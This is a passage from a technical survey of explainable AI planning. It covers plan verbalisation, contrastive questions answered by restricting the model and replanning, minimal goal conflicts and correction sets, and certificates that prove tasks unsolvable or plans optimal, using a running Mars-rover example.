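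Bercher and colleagues tested whether explanations made people more confident that they had connected the devices correctly. They randomly assigned 30 of 59 people to see two explanations at fixed points. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.50 with explanations and 4.66 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Bercher and colleagues offer several reasons for this result. People could switch the devices on to see whether they worked, so they had little need to reason about it. The explanations also appeared without anyone asking for them, and some participants may have suspected a trick. Confidence was very high in both groups, which left little room for improvement, and some people were certain of success even though they had forgotten to connect some of the cables. A useful explanation would have lowered those people's confidence. Confidence is a poor measure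 of understanding, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the explanations helped anyone understand the plan. Bercher and colleagues still conclude that explanations appear to be an important and beneficial feature, but they base this more on a few favourable comments than on the comparison between the groups.

### Putting a plan into words

Researchers have turned plans into text since at least the 1980s. In *NL Generation from Plans*, Mellish (1989) considered plans attractive for studying text generation because their content is fairly well defined whatever the subject. The main difficulty is deciding how much to include.

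*Verbalization* (Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, 2016) addresses this problem for a mobile robot that runs errands in university buildings. The simplest description of a route lists every distance and turn, which suits an engineer better than an office worker, so the paper introduces three settings. Abstraction sets the vocabulary, from map coordinates up to corridors and kitchens. Locality selects the part of the route to describe, and specificity sets how finely to divide it.

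Rosenthal and colleagues' program labels the points on the route with landmarks, keeps the part the user wants, divides it into segments and fills in a sentence template for each one. It merges neighbouring points that have the same label. In one example, it reduces a route across two floors to seven segments, from an office along a corridor to the lift, then over a bridge and past a kitchen to another corridor and the destination. Zhu, Perera and colleagues (2017) later built a similar system for a humanoid robot doing kitchen tasks, described in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*.

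*PlanVerb* extends the approach to plans in general and adds a fourth setting for how many reasons to give. Its developers, Canal, Krivić and colleagues (2022), in *PlanVerb*, ask the author of the domain model to tag each action with the parts of a sentence. For the rover's drive, the tags might be:

```
; verb = drive / travel
; subject = the rover
; prep = from ?x
; prep = to ?y !
```

The slash separates synonyms, and the exclamation mark means that even the shortest version must include the destination. The program conjugates the verb, so the same tags can describe a future, current or past step. It takes the reasons from causal links and distinguishes a step that directly enables the next one from a step whose effect matters only later.

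To shorten a plan, PlanVerb merges consecutive uses of the same action. Grasping A, then B, then C becomes grasping A, B and C, while driving from A to B and then from B to C becomes driving from A to C via B. At its briefest, it mentions only the steps that achieve a goal. In roughly this style, a detailed account of the rover plan would be:

> The rover will drive from the lander to the ridge so that it can sample the ridge and achieve the goal of having a ridge sample. It will then drive from the ridge to the crater so that it can photograph the crater and achieve the goal of having a crater photo. Finally, it will drive from the crater to the lander to achieve the goal of being back at the lander.

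The brief account would be:

> The rover will sample the ridge, photograph the crater and return to the lander.

Neither account mentions that the rover returns with an empty battery, which an operator would probably want to know. Nothing in the links or goals marks this as important. *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison* (Myers, 2006) addresses this problem by adding a separate description of which properties of tasks and objects are significant. This description, which someone has to write for each domain, lets a summary concentrate on a plan's key strategic elements.

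Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two accounts of the same plan for two office robots and asked why certain actions were in it. More than 80% answered correctly with the account that included reasons, compared with about half with a step-by-step account that did not. Because the reasons were stated in the account, this mainly shows that people could find and understand them. That account also summarized the plan by merging steps, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the merging.

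### Language models as translators

Templates and tags produce stiff sentences, and users have to phrase their questions in a form the program recognises. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use a language model for the conversation and conventional algorithms for the planning and explanation. Their explainer covers conflicts between goals, but the design could work with other kinds of explanation, including causal chains.

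Suppose the rover's operator asks, "Could it photograph the ridge as well?" The language model first classifies this as a question about whether a goal is achievable and matches "photograph the ridge" to a formal goal. If the goal is new to the system, another instance of the model writes a formula for it. The explainer then computes that the ridge photo cannot be combined with the sample, the crater photo and the return, because all four together need 11 units, and that dropping any one of them would make the rest possible. The language model puts this result into words, and may select from it or summarise it if it is long. Fouilhé and colleagues added a separate instance that suggests questions, because people in a pilot study struggled to think of any.

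In this arrangement, the language model doesn't do the calculation, but it still controls what goes into the explainer and what the user reads. If it tells the operator to give up the sample, the crater photo and the return, instead of only one of the three, the advice is badly wrong even though the formal result is correct.

Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from a study that compared this interface with templates. The model correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91. In most of the failures, it sent the question to the wrong place, either by asking for unnecessary clarification or by treating a new question as a follow-up and bypassing the explainer. The second error is more worrying because the user could receive a fluent answer with no new calculation behind it. The study did not test the translation of new goals, which the researchers had switched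 off to give all participants the same task. They considered the correctness of summarised explanations outside the paper's scope.

### Errors between the proof and the sentence

Templates can be wrong too. If ?x and ?y were swapped in the rover model's tags, the text would describe every drive backwards. A validator would not detect the error, because the tags are comments and have no effect on the plan. But a person can read all the tags for a small planning model once and correct them, whereas a language model may word each answer differently.

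Summarising can introduce an error even when every template is correct. In the variant where rocks have closed the track between the crater and the lander, a rover with 12 units of charge returns via the ridge in two consecutive drives. PlanVerb's merging rule combines these into one drive from the crater to the lander via the ridge, and its most abstract setting drops the "via". A reader told only that the rover will drive from the crater to the lander may reasonably assume that it will use the closed track.

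None of these systems came with a measurement of how often the final wording matched the plan or the formal explanation. Seegebarth and colleagues dealt only with the proofs. Ulm University's *PANDA Explanation*, a program based on their method, automatically translates its proofs into English or German, but its promise of provably correct answers applies to the logic, not to the wording. Bercher and colleagues measured users' confidence and their opinions of the assistant. Rosenthal and colleagues counted the words and numbers in their descriptions at different settings. Canal and colleagues came closest, since they tested whether readers picked up the right reasons, but only for a single plan. They also asked whether the sentences were grammatical, which does not show whether they described the plan correctly.

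### Necessary in this plan only

A faithfully worded chain may still not answer the question someone had in mind. Seegebarth and colleagues specify that a "necessary" step cannot be removed from this particular plan. Another plan may do without it. The rover's drive from the lander to the ridge is provably necessary under the rules, yet the crater-first loop never uses that drive and costs the same 10 units.

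The rules can even justify a pointless detour. If the rover has 14 units, it can drive to the ridge, back to the lander and to the ridge again before continuing as usual. This plan is valid and uses all 14 units. A program following the links would explain the return to the lander by saying that the rover has to be there to drive to the ridge. Each of the first three drives passes the test, because removing any one of them alone breaks the plan. But the plan still works if the first two are removed together, and it then uses 4 fewer units.

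A causal chain also doesn't show whether a safer action was available. If the rover took a steep track when it could have taken a gentler one, the chain from the steep drive to the goal would be just as complete. Krarup and colleagues observe that a plan conveys how to reach a goal "but not the reasons for the choices it embodies". Of the 168 questions they collected from people who had watched plans being carried out, 75 were about why an action was used rather than not used, the most common type. A causal chain explains why the action was used, but the question is also contrastive, and answering that part requires finding out what the planner could have done without the action.

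## Answering "why this rather than that?"

Someone who asks why the rover drives to the ridge usually has an alternative in mind. Researchers call this alternative the foil, and a question that names or implies one is a contrastive question. The same question can imply different foils. If the operator means "rather than skipping the ridge", the answer is that skipping it would leave the rover without a sample. If the operator means "rather than visiting the crater first", there is little to explain, because both loops use 10 units.

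Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

Tim Miller, who studied how social science research on explanation could inform AI, argued that why-questions are typically contrastive. In their agenda for explainable planning, Fox, Long and Magazzeni proposed answering such a question by producing a plan that follows the user's alternative and comparing it with the original.

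### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues collected 168 questions from 15 people who watched videos of three plans. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive types.

| Question | Times asked | What the alternative plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A not in the plan? | 17 | Include A |
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 | Leave out A |
| Why A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Keep the earlier steps, then do B |
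| Why does A come before B, rather than after? | 10 | Respect the opposite order |
| Why does A happen outside this time window? | 6 | Do A only inside the window, if at all |
| Why does A not happen in this time window? | 2 | Do A at least once inside the window |
| Why A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | Move A by at least the stated amount |

The high proportion of contrastive questions depends partly on how they were classified. Any "why A?" can be read as "why A rather than not A?", and almost half the questions fell into that category. The participants also knew the domain model. When engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users first asked general questions to check the model, then asked about particular actions once they trusted it.

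### Restricting the model and planning again

In Krarup and colleagues' method, the user asks such a question, a program turns its foil into a constraint and adds it to the domain model, and a planner solves the new task. The user then compares the new plan with the original. They write the restricted task as Π × φ, where Π is the original planning task and φ is the constraint. Every plan for Π × φ must be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ.

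Suppose the track between the lander and the crater is open and the operator wants only a crater photo and the rover's return. The planner proposes driving straight there and back, which uses 7 units. The operator asks, "Why not go out over the ridge?" One way to express this question in the model's terms is "Why is the drive from L to R not in the plan?"

The program needs a way to force that drive into the plan using ordinary PDDL. It gives the drive action one more effect, which records that the drive has happened, and adds the record for L to R to the goal:

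```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?x ?y - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (track ?x ?y)
                     (>= (charge) (track-cost ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (not (at ?x)) (at ?y)
               (decrease (charge) (track-cost ?x ?y))
               (driven ?x ?y)))

(:goal (and (photo C) (at L) (driven L R)))
```

No precondition mentions the new fact, so it does not affect what the rover can do. It only rules out plans that never use the drive. The planner now returns a different route:

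| Original plan | Cost | Plan with the ridge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from L to C | 3 | Drive from L to R | 2 |
| Photograph C | 1 | Drive from R to C | 2 |
| Drive from C to L | 3 | Photograph C | 1 |
| | | Drive from C to L | 3 |
| **Total** | **7** | **Total** | **8** |

The answer is that the rover can go out over the ridge, but this plan uses one more unit.

To forbid an action such as the drive from C to L, the program adds the fact "has not driven from C to L" to both the starting state and the goal, and makes the drive delete it. No action can restore the fact, so a plan that uses the drive can never reach the goal. If the operator asks why the rover returns directly from the crater, the plan made under this restriction takes it back over the ridge, again for 8 units.

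To answer "why A at this point, rather than B?", the program keeps the plan up to that point, applies B and plans again from the resulting state. In a warehouse example, a user asks why a robot called Tom prepares a shelf instead of loading the pallet next to him. Robots cannot prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet, and cannot unload a pallet onto an unprepared shelf. The other robot is already carrying a pallet, so if Tom loads one too, neither robot can prepare a shelf and neither can ever unload.

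This method may overstate the cost of B, because the planner chose the earlier steps to suit A. A user who cares about the action but not its position in the plan can instead forbid A and require B, which lets the planner change the earlier steps too.

### What the comparison proves

Each plan is evidence about what is possible. The 8-unit plan proves that a route with the ridge exists and that the cheapest such route costs at most 8. Since every plan for the restricted task is also a plan for the original one, a restriction can never lower the minimum cost. If c\* is the lowest cost of any plan for a task and π′ is the alternative plan, then:

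c\*(Π) ≤ c\*(Π × φ) ≤ cost(π′).

If the original plan is optimal, this becomes 7 ≤ c\*(Π × φ) ≤ 8 for the rover, and the operator already knows that going over the ridge cannot save charge, however poor the second planner is. But only an optimal second plan shows that the ridge adds exactly one unit. A weaker planner might send the rover over the ridge in both directions, using 9 units, and the operator would think that the ridge adds two.

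If neither plan is known to be optimal, the comparison proves much less. A worse alternative may only mean that the planner did badly on the second task, but a better one proves that the original plan was not optimal. If the planner had first proposed the 8-unit route, asking "why not go straight there?" would have led it to the 7-unit one. Such questions are useful to an expert who suspects that a plan is wasteful.

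These limits matter in practice because Krarup and colleagues work on planning problems that involve time and numbers, which are especially hard. Planning with numeric variables is undecidable in general, so no program can always find a plan or prove that none exists. If the planner returns nothing, the alternative may be impossible or the planner may have run out of time.

Their method also relies on turning the question into the right constraint. With 11 units, the rover could follow a valid but wasteful plan in which it photographs the crater, returns to the lander, and then drives to the ridge and back. This plan includes the drive from L to R, but the rover doesn't reach the crater by way of the ridge. The operator would have to notice this and ask again with a tighter constraint.

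### Explainable planning as a service

Because the restricted task is ordinary PDDL, a program can provide these answers without changing the planner. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* describes a wrapper that takes the model, the plan and the question, builds the restricted task, and passes it to the user's own planner. In a safety-critical setting, an operator may accept explanations only from the particular model they approved, so the wrapper validates each alternative plan against the original model before showing it.

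That check catches a restricted model that permits too much, but would miss one that accidentally permits too little. In that case the alternatives would all be valid, but the program might have ruled out the best one, making the user's suggestion look worse than it is.

Krarup and colleagues built a version that validates plans with VAL and shows the two plans side by side, with colours marking the actions that the planner added, removed or rescheduled. Users can apply another question to any earlier task, which produces a tree of restricted tasks. They can then explore ideas that cannot be expressed directly in the model. For example, a user who thinks a pallet takes too long to arrive cannot directly constrain the time between two actions, but can move the actions closer together over several questions.

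The process may end with the user accepting the original plan, choosing an alternative or rejecting every plan. The program cannot determine whether the user has understood anything, because it has no access to the user's view of the task.

### When the alternative is pointless

A planner can satisfy a constraint in a way the user wouldn't consider sensible. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, a user asks why Tom leaves a shelf without picking up the pallet there. In the alternative plan, Tom picks up the pallet and immediately puts it down, and the rest of the plan is much the same. This plan takes 23.5 time units instead of 20, but the user presumably wanted Tom to deliver the pallet, so the comparison is little help in judging that idea.

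An optimal planner does not always avoid this problem. If the operator asks why the rover doesn't photograph the lander, the optimal answer adds that photo to the crater trip for one more unit, and nothing else in the plan uses the photo.

Krarup and colleagues partly address this by requiring the suggested action to contribute to a goal. They give each fact a marked copy. The suggested action marks the facts it makes true, and any later action that uses a marked fact marks its own effects. They accept a plan only if at least one goal fact ends up marked, which guarantees a causal chain from the suggested action to a goal.

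The planner can still meet the chain requirement by adding unnecessary actions. In one test, the user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, which the original plan never needs. Without the requirement, Tom prepares the shelf, nobody uses it, and the plan takes 23 time units. With the requirement, the plan takes 29, and Tom carries a pallet to shelf 4, unloads it, loads it again and takes it to its destination. Preparing the shelf is now necessary for the unloading, but the plan would still be valid if the preparation, unloading and reloading were all removed together. The rover's detour to the ridge and back showed the same weakness in causal explanations.

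To rule out such groups of actions, a program would probably have to search through them and plan repeatedly. It isn't clear that a program should always rule them out, because, as Krarup and colleagues point out, a user may want to know whether a plan has room for an extra activity that serves no stated goal. For example, the pointless photo of the lander is a good answer for an operator who wants to know whether there is spare charge.

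### From one alternative to all of them

A single alternative plan may also differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) therefore ask what all the plans that satisfy the user's request have in common.

Their approach uses plan properties, which are yes-or-no features of a plan, such as whether it achieves a particular goal. Property p entails property q if every plan with p also has q. In symbols, this is M(p) ⊆ M(q), where M(p) is the set of plans with property p. The answer to "why not p?" is a list of unwelcome properties that p entails.

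They apply this to oversubscription planning, where some goals are compulsory, others are optional, and a limit on resources may prevent the plan from achieving them all. In one example, a truck has 13 units of fuel and three packages to deliver. The answer to "why don't you deliver package 0?" is that delivering it would force the truck to leave out package 1 or package 2. With 16 units of fuel, the truck would not have to leave out either of them to deliver package 0.

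In the closed-track variant of the rover task, suppose that returning to the lander is compulsory and that three other goals are optional.

| Optional goals achieved | Charge needed | Possible with 10 units? |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge photo | 5 | Yes |
| Ridge sample | 6 | Yes |
| Crater photo | 9 | Yes |
| Ridge sample and ridge photo | 7 | Yes |
| Ridge photo and crater photo | 10 | Yes |
| Ridge sample and crater photo | 11 | No |
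| All three | 12 | No |

The planner proposes taking both photos, and the operator asks why there is no sample. Every plan with the sample has to omit the crater photo, but some of them include the ridge photo, so the correct answer is that taking the sample rules out only the crater photo. If a planner merely has to include the sample, it might return a plan that samples the ridge and goes home. Comparing that plan with the original would wrongly suggest that taking the sample rules out both photos.

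### Minimal conflicts and correction sets

The ridge sample and the crater photo form a minimal conflict. A set of goals is a minimal conflict if no plan achieves all of them, but some plan achieves the rest if any one is dropped. No plan achieves all three optional goals either, but they are not a minimal conflict, because dropping the ridge photo leaves two goals that still conflict.

A minimal correction set is a smallest sufficient set of goals to give up, in the sense that keeping any of its members would make the rest impossible again. Formally, for a set of optional goals G:

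- C ⊆ G is a minimal conflict if no plan achieves C, but some plan achieves each proper subset of C.
- R ⊆ G is a minimal correction set if some plan achieves G \ R, but no plan achieves G \ R′ for any proper subset R′ of R.

The closed-track rover has two minimal correction sets, {ridge sample} and {crater photo}. Fouilhé and colleagues apply the same definitions to a parent who has time to cook dinner or take the children to a match, but not both, and whose third goal is shopping. By their definition, the only minimal conflict is {cooking, match}, although the paper misprints it as two separate sets.

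Conflicts explain why something is impossible, while correction sets tell the user how to make it possible. The difference matters when there are several conflicts. Suppose the track is open again but the rover has only 8 units. It can take the ridge sample and the ridge photo for 7 units, or the crater photo alone for 7. The sample and the crater photo would need 10, and the two photos would need 9. This gives:

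- Minimal conflicts: {ridge sample, crater photo} and {ridge photo, crater photo}.
- Minimal correction sets: {crater photo} and {ridge sample, ridge photo}.

If the operator asks why there is no crater photo, "because of the ridge sample" is true but incomplete. The ridge photo also conflicts with the crater photo, so the operator has to give up both the ridge sample and the ridge photo to get the crater photo.

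A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of every set in the family. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a hitting set. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, and vice versa, so each family determines the other.

The proof works because a plan for a set of goals also achieves any subset of them. Every impossible set therefore contains a minimal conflict. Giving up a set of goals R works exactly when the remaining goals contain no minimal conflict, which means R must include at least one goal from every minimal conflict. The smallest such sets are the minimal correction sets.

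In the other direction, a set of goals C is achievable exactly when the goals given up, those outside C, include a whole minimal correction set. So C is impossible exactly when it contains at least one goal from every minimal correction set, and the minimal sets that do so are the minimal conflicts.

The answer also depends on the plan under discussion. Fouilhé and colleagues consider only conflicts between the requested goals, A, and the goals the current plan already achieves, T. They take each minimal conflict C ⊆ T ∪ A, remove the goals in A and keep the smallest resulting sets. For the closed-track plan with both photos, this leaves {crater photo} as the reason for the missing sample. If the plan included only the ridge photo, no conflict would remain, and the correct answer would be that the rover could take the sample without giving anything up.

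### Finding the conflicts

One method in Eifler and colleagues' paper starts with all the optional goals and uses a planner to check whether they can be achieved together. If they can't, it tests each set formed by removing one goal, and repeats this for every impossible set it finds. An impossible set is a minimal conflict if removing any one of its goals makes the rest achievable together.

On the closed-track rover, the planner first finds that all three goals together are impossible. It then tests the three pairs and finds that only the sample and crater photo can't be achieved together. Last, it finds that each of those two goals is achievable alone, so the pair is a minimal conflict. This takes six tests in total. A second method starts with no optional goals and works up to larger sets, which suits tasks where only small sets are achievable.

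In the worst case, both methods need exponentially many tests and can return exponentially many results. Suppose a rover has 20 optional goals and can achieve any 10 of them but never 11. Every set of 11 goals is then a minimal conflict and every set of 10 is a minimal correction set, which gives 167,960 conflicts and 184,756 correction sets. A task that Fouilhé and colleagues used produced far fewer, but its 19 goals still gave 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets.

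Answering one question takes less work than finding every conflict, because the program makes the requested goals compulsory and looks only for conflicts among the rest.

In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues avoid much of the repeated planning. All the tests share the same actions and starting state, so a program can explore the reachable states once and reuse the result for every set of goals. One of their methods stores those states in a compact diagram. Another keeps a list of the largest goal sets reached so far and abandons any state from which it can prove the list cannot improve. With the cost limit at three quarters of the best known plan's cost, the earlier methods found all the conflicts in 522 of 1,517 benchmark tasks, while the new methods did so in 729 and 745.

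An answer based on conflicts is stronger than a single alternative plan, but harder to check. A validator can check the plan that takes both photos, but to be sure that no plan combines the sample with the crater photo, the user must trust the planner or have a certificate.

### Conditions on the whole route

Users may care about how a plan reaches its goals, such as which track it uses or what happens first. Suppose the original rover has 10 units of charge, the track is open, and the ridge sample and crater photo are optional goals. The operator considers the direct track to the crater dangerous and adds "never use the track between L and C" as a third property. The rover can satisfy any two of these properties, but satisfying all three takes 11 units, so they form a minimal conflict. This explains why the rover uses the dangerous track, which a causal chain could not do: avoiding the track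 would mean giving up the sample or the photo.

The first version of the method could handle this property, which depends only on whether the plan uses certain actions. Eifler and colleagues extended it to properties written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Such properties can express order, for example that the rover photographs the crater before it samples the ridge.

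A program translates the formula into an automaton, which tracks whether the plan has met or broken the condition so far. For the order of the photo and the sample, the automaton needs only three states: neither has happened yet, the photo came first, or the sample came first. The program adds the automaton's state to the planning task, along with a new goal that the condition holds at the end. The property is then another goal, so the same algorithms can find its conflicts.

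If the sample and photo are both compulsory, taking the photo first conflicts with never driving directly from L to C. The rover would have to cross the ridge, photograph the crater and return to the ridge for its sample, using 11 units. The researchers found that the more general method added little work for properties that the simpler one could handle. It scaled less well on other properties, but still reasonably.

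### Helping people who do not know what to ask

All these methods start with a question, but people may not have one. For this reason, users in the pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues asked only a narrow range of questions. The final system suggested questions to one group of users, and these suggestions accounted for 61.7% of the questions that group asked. The suggestions kept the conversation going, but they also influenced what users asked about. The system often suggested asking whether any more goals would fit, and that became the most common kind of question.

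Another approach lets people change the plan and see what happens. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a web tool in which users choose the properties they want, receive a plan, ask about those it lacks and revise their choice. This follows a proposal by David Smith, who argued that planners of space missions often discover their preferences by criticising draft plans. In the tool's delivery example, 11 properties produce 10 minimal conflicts. One answer is that avoiding a certain road would prevent the same truck from delivering two particular packages.

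Users can add properties as they go, and experts can supply templates such as "truck T uses the road between X and Y". But the program finds conflicts only among properties that someone has entered. If nobody enters a property about keeping some charge in reserve, users won't learn from the answers that the rover's plan uses all its charge.

*PlanPilot* helps users explore plans without formulating a question. Gnad, Correa and colleagues (2025) observe that listing the best plans takes a long time and tends to produce many similar ones. Their tool instead presents facets, which are actions that occur in some plans but not all. When the user requires or forbids a facet, the tool keeps only the plans that match.

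For the rover's original task with 10 units, only the two loops are valid. The six drives are facets because each occurs in only one loop. The ridge sample and the crater photo occur in both, so they are not facets. Requiring the drive from L to R leaves only the ridge-first loop, and forbidding it leaves only the other. The operator can discover in one step that the direction is a free choice, without having to think of the question first.

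Researchers are still developing both approaches. The 2026 ICAPS workshop programme included a paper by Schmalz, Groß and colleagues on the design of iterative planning with minimal conflicts. Another, by Santos, Fichte and Gnad, applied facets to policies, which specify what to do in each state instead of giving a single sequence of actions.

### Questions about continuous systems

A rover whose battery drains gradually as it drives is a hybrid system because it combines separate actions with continuous change. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends contrastive explanation to such systems by building a restricted model and planning again. Users can replace, forbid or reschedule actions. They can also ask why an action occurs so many times, or whether a plan could be shorter or take less time.

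Sarwar's tool can repeatedly tighten a restriction and plan again to look for a better alternative. To find a faster plan, for instance, it can set a time limit, then raise or lower it depending on the result. This improves on accepting the planner's first answer, but the result still depends on what the planner can find.

Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so a planner may fail to find a plan even when one exists. Sarwar therefore adds a separate analysis that tries to prove the restricted model has no plan within a given bound. If the proof succeeds, the user knows the suggestion is impossible within that bound, though a longer plan might still exist.

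## Explaining why a task has no solution

Anyone can check a plan by replaying it through a validator, but when a planner reports that no plan exists, there is nothing to replay. An operator who is told this about the closed-track rover may doubt it, and may also want to know what prevents a plan. Researchers have mostly dealt with these two concerns separately. A certificate lets a program confirm that the task is unsolvable, while an explanation shows a person something in the model that causes the failure, or a change to the model that would remove it.

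### What a failure report leaves open

A planner may return no plan for a solvable task because it ran out of time or has a bug. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) adds hardware faults and malice as possible causes. When the paper was written, no program could check a claim that a task was unsolvable. In the first planning competition for unsolvable tasks, held in 2016, a planner that wrongly reported a task as unsolvable would be disqualified from that task's whole domain. This discouraged guessing, but a false report could be detected only if somebody had a plan for the task.

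One way to prove that no plan exists is to list every state the agent can reach and show that none of them meets the goal. The list can be enormous, since 50 independent yes-or-no facts already allow about 10¹⁵ states. Other proofs may be much shorter, but there is strong reason to doubt that a short one always exists. If every unsolvable task had a proof of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, unsolvability would belong to NP. Since unsolvability is PSPACE-complete, every problem in PSPACE would then belong to NP, which few computer scientists believe. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, give this as the reason certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case.

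The same argument applies to plans, and the Tower of Hanoi shows that a solvable task may need an exponentially long one. In practice, most plans that people want are short. If an operator asks only whether a plan of up to 100 steps exists, the plan itself is short evidence for a "yes", but nobody knows a form of short evidence that covers every "no".

### A set of states that the rover cannot leave

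Eriksson and colleagues' certificates describe a set of states S that meets three conditions:

1. The starting state is in S.
2. No goal state is in S.
3. Every action that an agent can take in a state of S leads to another state of S.

Any sequence of actions then begins in S, stays in S and never reaches the goal. A set that meets the third condition is called inductive.

For the closed-track rover, let S contain every state in which the charge is lower than the entry in this table:

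| Still to collect | At L | At R | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge sample and crater photo | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Crater photo only | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ridge sample only | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The rover starts at L with 10 units and nothing collected, and 10 is less than 11, so the first condition holds. The second holds because the entry at the goal is 0 and the charge cannot be negative. The third holds because no action lowers the entry by more than the charge it uses. Sampling the ridge, for example, uses 2 units and lowers the entry by 2, either from 9 to 7 or from 4 to 2. If the charge is below the entry before an action, it is therefore still below it afterwards.

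Each entry is the least charge the rover would need to finish from that point, but a checker doesn't need this fact. It only tests the three conditions, however the planner computed the numbers.

Every unsolvable task has a certificate of this kind, because the set of all reachable states meets the conditions. A certificate's set may also include unreachable states, which often makes it easier to describe. The rover model has 528 combinations of position, charge, sample and photos if charge levels are whole numbers, but 12 numbers are enough to define S.

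Eriksson and colleagues work with models that have only facts, so the rover's charge would become eleven separate levels. A certificate describes S as a logical formula. To test the third condition, the checker takes one action at a time, builds a formula that describes every step the action could take from S, and tests whether this formula implies that the next state is in S. This implication is hard to test for arbitrary formulas, so the certificates use restricted forms. One is the binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests that can represent many states compactly. With these forms, the checking time is polynomial in the size of the certificate and the task, though the certificate may be huge.

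The method covers several kinds of search, and Eriksson and colleagues also added it to an existing planner. In their experiments, producing certificates added a tolerable overhead, and checking them took a lot of computation but was feasible in practice.

### Building a proof from dead ends

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) describe the drawbacks of their first certificates in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*. Each certificate was a single block with little internal structure, so if a planner produced an invalid one, the developer could hardly tell what had gone wrong. A certificate also could not combine two methods of detecting dead ends if they needed different kinds of formula.

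Their proof system instead builds the argument in steps. A state is dead if no plan passes through it. The checker first verifies basic statements about sets of states, for example that one set contains another. It then applies eleven fixed rules to derive which sets are dead. Under one rule, a set S is dead if every action from a state in S leads back into S or into a set already shown to be dead, and S contains no goal states except ones already shown to be dead.

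Two steps for the closed-track rover are:

1. At the ridge with at most 1 unit, the rover can only take photographs, which leave it at the ridge with less charge. None of these states meets the goal, so all of them are dead.
2. At the crater with at most 3 units, the rover can take photographs or drive to the ridge, where it arrives with at most 1 unit. Step 1 covers those arrivals, so these crater states are dead as well.

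Further steps can work backwards in the same way until they show that the starting state is dead, which proves the task unsolvable. Other rules work in the opposite direction, from the goal states to the states that could lead to them. If a proof is invalid, the checker can identify the step that fails. Different parts of a proof can use different kinds of formula, so a planner can combine methods that the earlier certificates kept separate.

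The checker may have bugs too. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert's tutorial *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* recommends verifying it with a theorem prover, as Abdulaziz and Lammich did with their plan validator.

### Certifying that a plan is optimal

A claim that a plan is optimal is also a claim that no better plan exists. Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson proposed two kinds of optimality certificate in 2023. The first turns the question into whether a new task is unsolvable, but that task can be exponentially larger than the original. The second extends the 2018 proof system. According to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025), it avoids that growth but suits too few planning methods.

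Dold and colleagues' own certificates use a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of reaching it. To prove that no plan costs less than B, the certificate must show that:

- the set contains the starting state with cost 0;
- every action leads from a pair in the set to another pair in the set;
- every goal state in the set has a cost of at least B.

For the original rover, with the track open, B is 10. A suitable set contains every pair for which the cost so far plus the least cost of finishing is at least 10. At the start, this sum is 0 + 10. Each action raises the cost so far by at least as much as it lowers the least cost of finishing, so the sum never falls. At the goal, the least cost of finishing is 0, so the cost so far must be at least 10. With the track closed and the battery limit ignored, the same method proves that no plan costs less than 11.

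The proofs consist of inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1, and an existing program, VeriPB, can check them. An ordinary validator confirms the plan's validity and cost, and a separate checker confirms that no plan has a lower cost, so neither check relies on the planner.

Dold and colleagues show how to produce the proof during A\*, a widely used search algorithm that combines the cost so far with an estimate of the remaining cost. The value of B is unknown until A\* finds a plan, so the algorithm logs its reasoning with placeholders and fills them in at the end. An analysis of the algorithm with two kinds of estimate suggests that logging increases the work by at most a constant factor. This result is theoretical, and the factor could still be large enough to matter in a working planner. Dold and colleagues also conjecture that the certificates will suit many other planning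 methods.

### Certificates for tasks with time and numbers

Temporal planners are complicated, and their algorithms would have to change substantially to produce certificates. Wang and Abdulaziz avoid this by translating the planning task into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. An unverified program searches the network and produces a certificate that no run reaches the goal. A formally verified program then checks the certificate.

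The translation is intricate, so they proved in Isabelle/HOL that every valid plan corresponds to a run that reaches the goal. If there is no such run, there is no valid plan. However, a run that reaches the goal could correspond to an invalid plan, because the translation tests numerical invariants only when an action starts and ends. This might prevent the system from recognising an unsolvable task, but it could not make the system report a solvable task as unsolvable.

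As in Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator, the PDDL parser is unverified, and so is the program that grounds the actions. If the grounder left out an action, the system could correctly certify that the remaining actions never reach the goal, even if the original task had a solution. The proofs need less trust, whoever wrote them, because Isabelle checks them. It checked the 15,800 lines that extend the system to numbers, more than 99% of which came from Anthropic's language model Claude.

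Wang and Abdulaziz tested the system on 397 tasks, allowing 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory for each. It proved 75 of them unsolvable, ran out of time on 176 and ran out of memory on 135. Five unverified methods each proved between 2 and 146 tasks unsolvable. The planner OPTIC proved 106, and for 101 of these it only had to detect that no robot had enough charge to move. Checking battery charge directly can therefore prove a task unsolvable when a search through many combinations of actions runs out of time.

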